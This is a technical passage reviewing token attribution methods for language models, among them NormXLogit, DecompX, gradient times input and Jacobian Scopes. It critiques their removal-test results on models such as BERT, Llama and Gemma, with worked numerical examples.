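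Other models do not follow this rule. BERT uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, but many recent large models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use separate ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. With separate matrices, almost all input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values. With a shared matrix, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so the rarest tokens had short vectors. Both measurements come from early in training, and the pattern may change later.

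Abbasi and colleagues also argue that longer vectors contribute more to attention, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors. But models normalise the vectors first. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-2 divides each token's vector by its standard deviation before the first attention layer. The vectors (3, −3) and (1, −1) both become (1, −1), so the longer one has no advantage. BERT also normalises its vectors in every layer, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) therefore doubt, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, that length can encode importance inside BERT. If length predicts importance, the likelier reason is that rare words tend to carry more of a text's content.

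### The calculation

A classifier consists of a language model and a head, a small network that turns one vector into a logit for each label. The head normally reads a single position. In BERT this is [CLS], a special token at the start of the text, and in Llama 2 it is the last token. NormXLogit also applies the head to the other positions:

1. Run the model once and keep the final-layer vector hᵢ of every token.
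2. Find the predicted label ŷ in the usual way.
3. Apply the head to each hᵢ and read the logit of ŷ. Abbasi and colleagues call this logit LogAt.
4. Multiply it by the length of the token's input embedding eᵢ.

scoreᵢ = |eᵢ| × head(hᵢ)[ŷ]

Suppose BERT classifies "The film is slow but charming" as positive. Each length below is Li and colleagues' average for words of about the same frequency, and the logits are invented. The last column shows the scores after subtracting 10 from both labels' logits.

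| Word | Length | Logit of "positive" | Score | Score with logits lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | −8.74 |
| film | 1.04 | 1.3 | 1.35 | −9.05 |
| is | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −8.55 |
| slow | 1.22 | −1.5 | −1.83 | −14.03 |
| but | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1.33 | −8.17 |
| charming | 1.45 | 2.4 | 3.48 | −11.02 |

"Charming" scores highest and "slow" has a negative score, which is sensible. Multiplying by length also moves "film" just above "but". The scores add up to 6.04, but they do not satisfy completeness, because this total has no fixed relation to the classifier's logit at [CLS].

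The last column shows a flaw in the formula. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A classifier whose logits are all 10 lower would therefore make identical predictions, but "charming" would fall from first place to fifth. LogAt alone would keep its ranking, because every token's logit falls by the same amount. Multiplying by length makes the constant change the scores of long vectors more than those of short ones. NormXLogit therefore violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind IG. Replacing the logit with the difference between the two labels' logits would fix this.

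For regression, where the head outputs one number, LogAt is the distance between the token's output and the model's prediction. As written, this reverses the logic of the classification score, because a token whose output matches the prediction exactly scores zero. Abbasi and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

### Removing the highest-scored tokens

Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, DeBERTa and BERT after fine-tuning each model for four tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. In STS-B, the model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5.

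The table shows comprehensiveness, averaged over different shares of removed tokens. For the first three tasks, it is the fall in the probability of the predicted label, so higher is better. For STS-B, it is the remaining correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones, so lower is better. DecompX is a method built for models like BERT.

| Task and model | Random | IG | Length alone | LogAt alone | NormXLogit | DecompX |
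|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Llama 2 | 0.256 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 | – |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.386 | – |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.245 | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.574 |
| MultiNLI, Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 | – |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.548 | 0.566 | – |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
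| QNLI, Llama 2 | 0.284 | 0.336 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 | – |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.474 | – |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.460 |
| STS-B, Llama 2 | 0.283 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.167 | 0.233 | – |
| STS-B, DeBERTa | 0.430 | 0.227 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.320 | – |
| STS-B, BERT | 0.457 | 0.370 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.281 | 0.336 |

NormXLogit beats IG in 10 of the 12 rows, LogAt alone beats IG in 9, and length alone beats IG in 4. Most of the method's success therefore comes from the output layer. Multiplying by length did not help on Llama 2, where NormXLogit tied with LogAt on SST-2, led by 0.001 on MultiNLI, and did worse on the other two tasks. Length alone did no better than random on MultiNLI and QNLI with that model.

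Embedding length did best on STS-B, where it beat every other method on DeBERTa. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the paired sentences tend to start the same way and differ near the end, in rarer words that have longer embeddings. If so, the result depends on how the dataset's pairs were built.

The comparison puts IG at a disadvantage. Abbasi and colleagues summed the absolute values of each token's IG scores, which removes the sign. If "slow" strongly lowers the probability of "positive", it ranks among the most important words, even though removing it raises the model's confidence. NormXLogit and DecompX keep the sign and rank such words last in classification. Dropping the sign may partly explain why IG did worse than random on SST-2 with Llama 2, for which Abbasi and colleagues also reduced the number of steps from 50 to 25. Summing the IG scores with their signs would have made the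 test fairer.

Abbasi and colleagues did not report a correlation between NormXLogit and IG, so their results do not show whether the two methods rank tokens similarly.

### DecompX

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, take a more exact approach. They split every vector inside the model into parts, one for each input token, and carry the parts separately through each layer:

- **Attention.** The output is a weighted sum, so DecompX applies the same weights to each part as the model applies to the whole vector.
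- **Normalisation.** DecompX subtracts each part's own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
- **Feed-forward network.** Its activation function is not linear, so DecompX multiplies each part by the ratio of the function's output to its input. If parts of 5 and −1 add up to 4, and the function turns 4 into 3, the parts become 3.75 and −0.75.
- **Biases.** These are constants that belong to no token. DecompX divides each bias among the parts, giving more to those that are long and closely aligned with it.

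The parts of the [CLS] vector then go through the head, which gives each token a signed contribution to each label's logit. These contributions add up exactly to the logit. IG scores add up to the change in output from a baseline input, which DecompX doesn't need. However, DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so its scores leave out a token's effect on how much attention other tokens receive.

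In Modarressi and colleagues' own tests on BERT, DecompX had a comprehensiveness of 0.627 on SST-2, against 0.340 for IG. On MultiNLI the figures were 0.703 and 0.579. Here too, IG's scores had no signs, because the researchers used the length of each token's vector of scores. Their step size of 0.1 also implies only about 10 steps. When they kept only the top 10 per cent of tokens on SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.89 per cent by 2.64 points with DecompX and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

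Leaving the head out of DecompX lowered comprehensiveness more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. This supports Abbasi and colleagues' decision to use the head. It also weakens their claim that NormXLogit outperforms DecompX on regression, because for STS-B they used the lengths of DecompX's parts instead of passing the parts through the regression head. The head has a single output, so DecompX could have included it.

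Modarressi and colleagues tested only English classification and lacked the resources to test large models. The idea extends to newer architectures, since *DePass* (2025) carries decomposed vectors through models with Llama's kind of normalisation, which rescales all the parts by the same factor.

### Keeping only the highest-scored tokens

NormXLogit does much worse on sufficiency, the test that keeps the highest-scored tokens and removes the rest. In the table, lower is better for the first three tasks and higher is better for STS-B.

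| Task and model | Random | IG | NormXLogit | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Llama 2 | 0.241 | 0.256 | 0.177 | – |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.274 | 0.188 | 0.200 | – |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.241 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.064 |
| MultiNLI, Llama 2 | 0.404 | 0.442 | 0.432 | – |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa | 0.416 | 0.219 | 0.305 | – |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 0.362 | 0.221 | 0.381 | 0.157 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | 0.285 | 0.228 | 0.247 | – |
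| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.273 | – |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.272 | 0.163 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| STS-B, Llama 2 | 0.347 | 0.330 | 0.235 | – |
| STS-B, DeBERTa | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.538 | – |
| STS-B, BERT | 0.428 | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.659 |

NormXLogit beats IG in only 2 of the 12 rows and does worse than random in 3. Abbasi and colleagues explain that tokens often matter through their interaction with the surrounding text. They think NormXLogit finds tokens that are necessary in context but lose their effect without it.

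That is not the whole explanation, because DecompX also finds necessary tokens and does not fail in the same way. On BERT's three classification tasks, it has the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. The texts therefore contain tokens that are both necessary and close to sufficient, and NormXLogit misses many of them. Strong interactions would also hurt every method, as they do with the toy function F = ab.

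Llama 2's left-to-right processing may explain some of the failures. Its vector for a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the head cannot predict how two sentences are related from the first sentence's vectors. NormXLogit may therefore take most of its top tokens from one sentence, and a model given only those tokens cannot compare the two. Two of the three results worse than random come from Llama 2 on sentence pairs. Counting how many top tokens come from each sentence would test this explanation. The explanation would not cover the third result, which comes from BERT, because BERT's vectors depend on both earlier and later tokens.

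### Grammar sentences with a known deciding word

BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "The sister of doctors writes", "sister" determines that the verb must be "writes", not "write". Abbasi and colleagues used five types of BLiMP sentence, covering verbs, determiners such as "this" and "these", and reflexive pronouns such as "itself". They masked the word to predict, trained RoBERTa to choose the correct form, and checked whether each method scored the deciding word highly.

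The paper measures the deciding word's share of the total score and its average precision, which is 1 divided by the word's rank when there is only one deciding word. In the paper's example, "Karla thinks about it", the words score 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The deciding word, "Karla", has a share of 0.3 and, because it ranks second, an average precision of 0.5.

By the first measure, NormXLogit did better in almost every layer than three methods that analyse the model's internal vectors. Abbasi and colleagues did not include IG, so the test does not show whether NormXLogit or IG is better at finding the words that decide the model's output.

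Length alone had a share of 0.14 and an average precision of 0.35, which is about what chance would give, though Abbasi and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that length is informative. If one token in n is the deciding word, equal scores give it a share of 1/n, and a random order gives an expected average precision of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. For n = 7 these are 0.14 and 0.37, and for n = 8 they are 0.13 and 0.34. The paper's example sentences have four or five words, which makes seven or eight tokens with the full stop and the two special tokens at the ends. Leaving out the special tokens would raise the chance level.

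The best results came from reading the logit of the word "plural" instead of the word that RoBERTa had to predict. In layer 7 this gave a share of 0.28 and an average precision of 0.50. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the sentences, in which the correct verb always depends on grammatical number. A high logit for "plural" at "sister" suggests that the token's vector contains information about number, but does not show that RoBERTa used that information to choose the verb. The same doubt applies to LogAt in general, because it reads what a vector contains without measuring the vector's effect on the prediction.

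### Time and memory

Abbasi and colleagues timed the methods on BERT with a 48 GB graphics card. The table gives seconds per text.

| Tokens | IG | DecompX | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 120 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 360 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 512 | 1.79 | 2.36 | 0.36 |

NormXLogit was 2.3 times as fast as IG at 40 tokens and 5 times as fast at 512. The difference in computation is larger, since NormXLogit takes one forward pass and IG with 50 steps takes the equivalent of about 150. NormXLogit's running time hardly changes with the length of the text, so most of it is probably fixed overhead.

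Running many texts at once spreads that overhead across them. With 512-token texts and the largest batch that fitted in memory, NormXLogit took 0.0005 seconds per text and IG took 1.41 seconds, about 2,800 times as long. NormXLogit could process 750 texts at once, IG two, and DecompX one.

IG's memory use partly reflects how the researchers ran it. Two texts with 50 steps each make 100 inputs, which is also the largest batch for a method that uses a single gradient, so the experiment probably ran all the steps of each text at once. Running them in smaller groups would use less memory. DecompX's memory use is harder to avoid because each of 512 positions needs 512 parts, and each part is a vector of 768 numbers in BERT. That makes about 200 million numbers for one text in a single layer.

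For short texts, DecompX is the better choice on BERT. It takes about as long as NormXLogit on texts of up to 120 tokens and is more faithful on all three classification tasks. NormXLogit is more useful for long texts, large collections, and models that DecompX does not support.

### What the final vectors have to contain

Reading a token's importance from its final vector makes sense only if that vector still represents the token. As evidence that it does, Abbasi and colleagues cite Kobayashi and colleagues, who divided the output of each attention block into a part from the token itself and a part from its context. In BERT-base, the context's share was 19 per cent on average. An estimate from attention weights alone would have been 97 per cent, because it ignores the connection that carries each token's own vector past the attention heads.

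But BERT-base has 12 layers. If each one kept 81 per cent of the token's own part and none of the lost part returned, only 8 per cent would remain at the end. This estimate is crude because the shares compare vector lengths and leave out the feed-forward networks, but it shows that a token can supply most of its own vector at each layer and still not account for most of the final one.

The assumption is weaker for Llama 2. Kobayashi and colleagues studied only models trained to fill in masked words, and they note that this training also teaches the model to reconstruct the words it can see. Llama 2 learned to predict the next token, so its final vector at each position has to represent what comes next.

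In a Llama 2 classifier, the head's output at each token is close to the label the model would predict if the text ended there. In "a great film with", the logit at "with" may be high only because "great" came earlier. The last token always gets the logit of the whole prediction, even if it is a full stop. Fine-tuning also trains the head at only one position, so its output elsewhere may be unreliable. LogAt still beat random removal on all four tasks with Llama 2, so these scores contain useful information.

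### From classifiers to generated text

The problem is worse in free text generation. The output layer gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and NormXLogit would use the generated token's logit at every earlier position. In the prompt about Dave, the logit of "golf" at "lawyer" measures how well "golf" fits as the next word after "lawyer". That logit is probably low, even if Dave being a lawyer makes golf a more likely hobby. BLiMP does not test this case, because RoBERTa fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of it.

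Logits from different positions are not strictly comparable either. A model could add 5 to all the logits at one position without changing any probability, but that position's score would rise. Using log-probabilities would remove this problem, though not the first one.

Results for classifiers are also simpler to interpret because the target is one of a few labels. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their attribution to a generated token's logit and to the same token's log-probability. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.57.

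Removal tests also behave differently on ordinary text. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested attribution on sentences from the Pile, a large text collection, and kept only cases where the model confidently predicted a content word. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets were newlines or punctuation marks, which become more likely as the context disappears. Removing the most important tokens can then raise the target's probability, so a faithful method could get a poor comprehensiveness score.

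## Using one gradient instead of many

NormXLogit uses the contents of a token's final vector and doesn't measure how the output responds to the token. A gradient measures that response and takes one backward pass to compute. The proxies in this family compute the target's gradient only at the real prompt, skipping the rest of the path that integrated gradients (IG) follows.

### Turning a gradient into a score

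Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient with respect to e, with one slope for each number in e. Two common methods compute a score for the token from e and g.

- **Gradient norm** is the length of g. It gives the largest change in the target, per unit of movement, that a tiny change to the embedding can cause. It is never negative.
- **Gradient times input** multiplies each number in e by its slope and adds the products. It estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the slopes stay the same all the way. It can be negative.

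*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change. It is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. Gradient times input is useful for explaining the result. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so the first accounts for most of the final sum.

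Papers differ in which score they call "gradient times input". *ABLE* multiplies each entry of the token's embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the products, while Liu and colleagues take the length of the vector of products. For the embedding e = (2, −1) and gradient g = (1, 2), the products are 2 and −2. Their sum is 0, but the vector of products has length 2.83.

### When one step is enough

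With a baseline input of zeros, gradient times input is IG with a single step, taken at the real input. The difference between this score and the exact IG score is

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ [gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(αx)] dα,

where gᵢ(x) is the slope for the i-th number at the real input and gᵢ(αx) is its slope at a point on the path. The difference is zero if the slope stays constant along the path. For a linear function F = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, both methods give wᵢxᵢ.

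With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input can give the same scores as IG even when the function isn't linear. For F = min(a, b) at (1, 3), the slopes are 1 for a and 0 for b all along the path, so the two methods agree. They also agree for any function where scaling all the inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores from either method match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. They also tested a nearly linear model, a very shallow network that classified film reviews. Each word contributed almost independently of its context, and all the methods they tested gave equivalent results.

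### Where one gradient fails

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat at x = 2, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, while IG attributes the full rise of 1 to x. This failure is called saturation. A single gradient can also overstate an effect. The function max(0, x − 1) is flat until x = 1 and then rises with slope 1, so at x = 2 gradient times input is 2 × 1 = 2, although the output has risen by only 1.

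The table compares the scores for these functions and for the two toy functions with inputs of 1 for a token that is present.

| Function and input | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | IG | Effect of removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x), x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x − 1), x = 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b), at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| ab, at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
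| a + b − ab, at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the last two rows, gradient times input disagrees with IG but matches the effect of removing one token. With b fixed, both functions are linear in a, so the slope at the real prompt gives the exact effect of removing a. More generally, gradient times input is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing one token while the others stay in place. Ancona and colleagues found that, for one network trained to recognise handwritten digits, it approximated single removals better than the other gradient methods. Gradient times input may therefore disagree with IG only because it is closer to the effect of removing one token.

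It also inherits ablation's blind spot: when either of two facts is enough for a prediction, both can get a gradient close to zero.

A form of saturation also occurs at a language model's output. If the model gives a response token probability p, the gradient of its log-probability contains the factor 1 − p. For a single output token, this factor scales all the prompt tokens' scores equally, so their ranking doesn't change. But if a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.5, the factors are 0.01 and 0.5, and the second token counts about 50 times as heavily in the combined map. IG gives the first token its full weight because IG's scores include the whole rise in that token's log-probability from the baseline. Using logits as the target removes the factor. Jantsch and colleagues cite vanishing gradients for confident predictions as one reason why layer-wise target propagation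 (LTP) explains logits.

Gradient times input does not satisfy completeness. Its total over all tokens measures how fast the target would change if every embedding grew by the same percentage. Models such as Llama normalise each vector before every block, which cancels much of the effect of this growth, so the total may be small even when the prompt strongly affects the target. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the total score and the logit on 200 factual statements. The normalised gap was 1.01 for gradient times input and 0.73 for LTP. If the gap is a share of the logit, as its name suggests, scores that add up to zero would have a gap of 1.

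### Better use of one backward pass

The single gradient can be taken halfway along the path instead of at the real input. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, Captum's default rule for placing IG's steps, puts a single step there. For both toy functions the slope at that point is 0.5, so one gradient reproduces the IG scores exactly. This works whenever the slope changes at a constant rate along the path. It fails for 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 3, because the function is flat at the halfway point. In a language model, the halfway point consists of half-sized embeddings that match no words, so the gradient there may poorly reflect how the model processes the real prompt.

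DeepLIFT instead runs the model on the baseline input and the real input, then replaces the slope of each non-linear step with its average slope between the two. In the saturation example, 1 − x goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the real input, and max(0, 1 − x) goes from 1 to 0. The average slope of that step is 0.5, and x rises by 2, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with IG.

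Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores correlated very highly with IG's on most of their tasks. The exception was a network with gates, which multiply one computed number by another. DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness for such products. They are common in language models, where attention multiplies vectors by computed weights and many feed-forward blocks contain gates.

For products, LTP computes the score once with the gate fixed and once with the other factor fixed, then gives each result half the weight. Applied to F = ab, this gives a and b 0.5 each, as IG does. The weights need not be equal, and Jantsch and colleagues found that token scores were best when 50 to 70 per cent of the weight went to the paths that carry content and the rest went to gates and attention weights.

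### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues use the ordinary gradient but change the target. Their method, Jacobian Scopes, starts from the model's final vector y at the last position. The output layer produces the logits by multiplying y by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of slopes that shows how every number in y responds to every number in the embedding of token t. If the vectors have 2,048 numbers, computing the full table takes 2,048 backward passes. But each score needs only the response of y in one chosen direction v:

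influenceₜ = |vᵀJₜ|

The vector-Jacobian product vᵀJₜ is the gradient of the single number v·y with v held fixed, so one backward pass computes it for every token in the prompt. Its length is the most that y can move along v per unit of change in the token's embedding, when that change is tiny. The three variants differ only in v.

| Variant | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of W for the target token | The target token's logit |
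| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted probabilities most | The whole set of probabilities |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The length of y, as a measure of confidence |

**Semantic Scope** is the norm of the gradient of the target token's logit. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B is given instructions in the style of a system prompt, and the logit of "truthful" depends most on the word "deceive".

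**Fisher Scope** does not need a target token. It measures a change in the predicted probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. This divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the real prompt is zero and an ordinary gradient method would give every token a score of zero. The second-order term is informative, and it depends on the Fisher information matrix

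Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities. Fisher Scope uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as v. The matrix depends only on W and p, so finding v takes some extra calculation but no further pass through the network.

If only two next tokens are plausible, such as "golf" and "tennis", the matrix has a single relevant direction, the row of W for "golf" minus the row for "tennis". A prompt token that raises both logits equally gets a Fisher score of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Semantic Scope can still give that token a high score when "golf" is the target.

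With more candidates, one direction captures only part of the effect. On 1,000 passages, the main direction accounted for 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten for about 65 per cent. Using 256 directions improved removal test results only slightly but took 256 backward passes.

**Temperature Scope** treats the length of y as confidence, because lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73 per cent, and tripling the logits raises that to 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues recommend this variant when a model has to continue a series of numbers. When Llama continued a chaotic series, earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one scored highest.

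The length of y is only weakly linked to the model's confidence. Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 normalise the final vector before the output layer, then multiply each entry by a learned weight, and its length varies only because of this multiplication. If the weights were all equal, y would always have the same length and Temperature Scope would score every token zero. The model can also become more confident by changing the direction of y, which Temperature Scope ignores.

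### Removal tests on six models

Liu and colleagues compared the Scopes with IG and gradient times input on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks followed by their English translations, and the target is the last word of the translation. IG used a baseline of zeros and 20 evenly spaced steps. For every method, a token's score was the length of its vector.

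The test replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the correct token's log-probability. The table shows the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Here a more negative number is better, and the scale differs from ERASER's. The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model and dataset | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
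|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, IWSLT2017 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
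| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT2017 | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT2017 | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
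| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Whether IG beats gradient times input depends on the model. On Qwen2.5, the two methods score within 0.01 of each other in all four rows, and both score −1.39 for the 3B model on LAMBADA. On Llama-3.2 3B with LAMBADA, gradient times input is far better than IG (−1.12 against −0.69), possibly because IG favours early tokens in Llama models. On Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017, IG beats every other method.

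Liu and colleagues did not correlate the scores, so equal AOPC doesn't show that two methods rank tokens alike.

Multiplying by the embedding made no consistent difference. Semantic Scope, which leaves the embedding out, did better than gradient times input in six rows and worse in the other six.

Fisher Scope beat IG in eleven of the twelve rows. In a paired test on individual passages, the best Scope significantly beat the better of IG and gradient times input in ten rows. But the researchers picked the best of three Scopes and the better of the two other methods using the same passages, which gives the Scopes a slight advantage. Most of the gains were small. On Llama-3.2 1B with LAMBADA, the gain was 0.036, compared with a gap of about 1 between gradient times input and random scores.

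### Why scores without a target did so well

In a test based on the correct token's probability, Fisher and Temperature Scope usually beat methods that use that token, even though they don't use it themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

The result could also arise because Semantic Scope, gradient times input and IG all explained the correct token's logit, while the test measured its log-probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* found that rankings for these two targets can differ considerably. When only two tokens are plausible, the gradient of the log-probability points in the same direction as Fisher Scope's v, so the two methods would rank the prompt's tokens identically. Running the target-specific methods on the log-probability would show how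 much of Fisher Scope's advantage remains.

A random direction v would be another useful control. Some tokens may strongly affect y in almost every direction, so nearly any v would work for detecting them. That could explain why Temperature Scope does well on text despite its weak link to confidence.

### Zero vectors and padding tokens

Replacing tokens with zero vectors should favour IG and gradient times input, since both measure a movement towards zero and the Scopes do not. To check how much the choice of replacement matters, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the embedding of each model's padding token. The table shows some of the results.

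| Model and dataset | Replacement | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 | −1.86 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
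| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | Padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

With padding, A Scope had the best or joint best result for every model and dataset. Switching from zero vectors to padding matters more for the comparison between IG and a single gradient. Gradient times input loses its large lead over IG on Gemma-3 1B, and IG loses its only clear win, which was on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017. Liu and colleagues suggest that this win may come from Gemma's mixture of local and global attention, but the padding results suggest that it depends on the zero vectors.

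Zeros and padding both hide which token was there, so if zeros do two or three times as much damage on Gemma, much of that damage probably comes from the zeros themselves. One possible cause is zeroing the first token, which later positions may rely on as an attention sink. Repeating the test with the first token always left in place would check this.

With zero vectors, therefore, neither method is better everywhere. One gradient did better on Gemma-3 1B, and IG did better on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017. The results for the other two families are more stable. On Llama, gradient times input beat IG in seven of the eight comparisons across both replacements and tied in the eighth. On Qwen2.5, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in all eight.

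Padding isn't a neutral replacement either. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid end-of-text markers because they can act as attention sinks, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single replacement. The method tries every vocabulary token at the position under study and averages the resulting probabilities of the response, weighting each token by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. The score is the log of the ratio of the response's original probability to this average. The weighting favors plausible replacements, but the method needs about one run per vocabulary token at each position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is about a million runs.

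### A test that IG won

Jantsch and colleagues also replaced tokens with zeros, but in their tests IG beat gradient times input for every model and dataset. The plain gradient was less consistent. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat gradient times input on Known 1000 (10.80 versus 8.69), but on SQuAD it scored −3.27, worse than random scores.

The rules about which tokens the test could remove may explain part of the conflict. For SQuAD and IMDb, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the paragraph or review, and for Known 1000 they excluded special tokens. If IG gives inflated scores to the first tokens of a prompt, these rules would often keep those tokens out of the test, so the inflated scores would lower IG's results less. In a test that allows any token to be removed, those tokens would take up places near the top of IG's ranking.

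Liu and colleagues also used lengths throughout, so their results say little about signed scores.

### Time, memory and access

Liu and colleagues timed one translation prompt on an RTX A4000 graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027, for a total of 0.096 seconds. At that speed, 20 sequential steps of integrated gradients would take 1.9 seconds, and 50 would take 4.8.

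The backward pass was faster than expected from the usual rule of thumb, that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. That rule comes from training, where each layer needs gradients for both its weights and its inputs. Attribution needs only the input gradients, which take about as much computation as a forward pass. The remaining difference may come from fixed overheads, which can account for most of the run time on a short prompt.

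Using one gradient takes little compute, which makes large studies practical. *ABLE* used gradient times input on 239 models with up to 72 billion parameters, with 1,200 questions for each model. IG with 50 steps would have required 50 times as many passes for these 286,800 model-question pairs.

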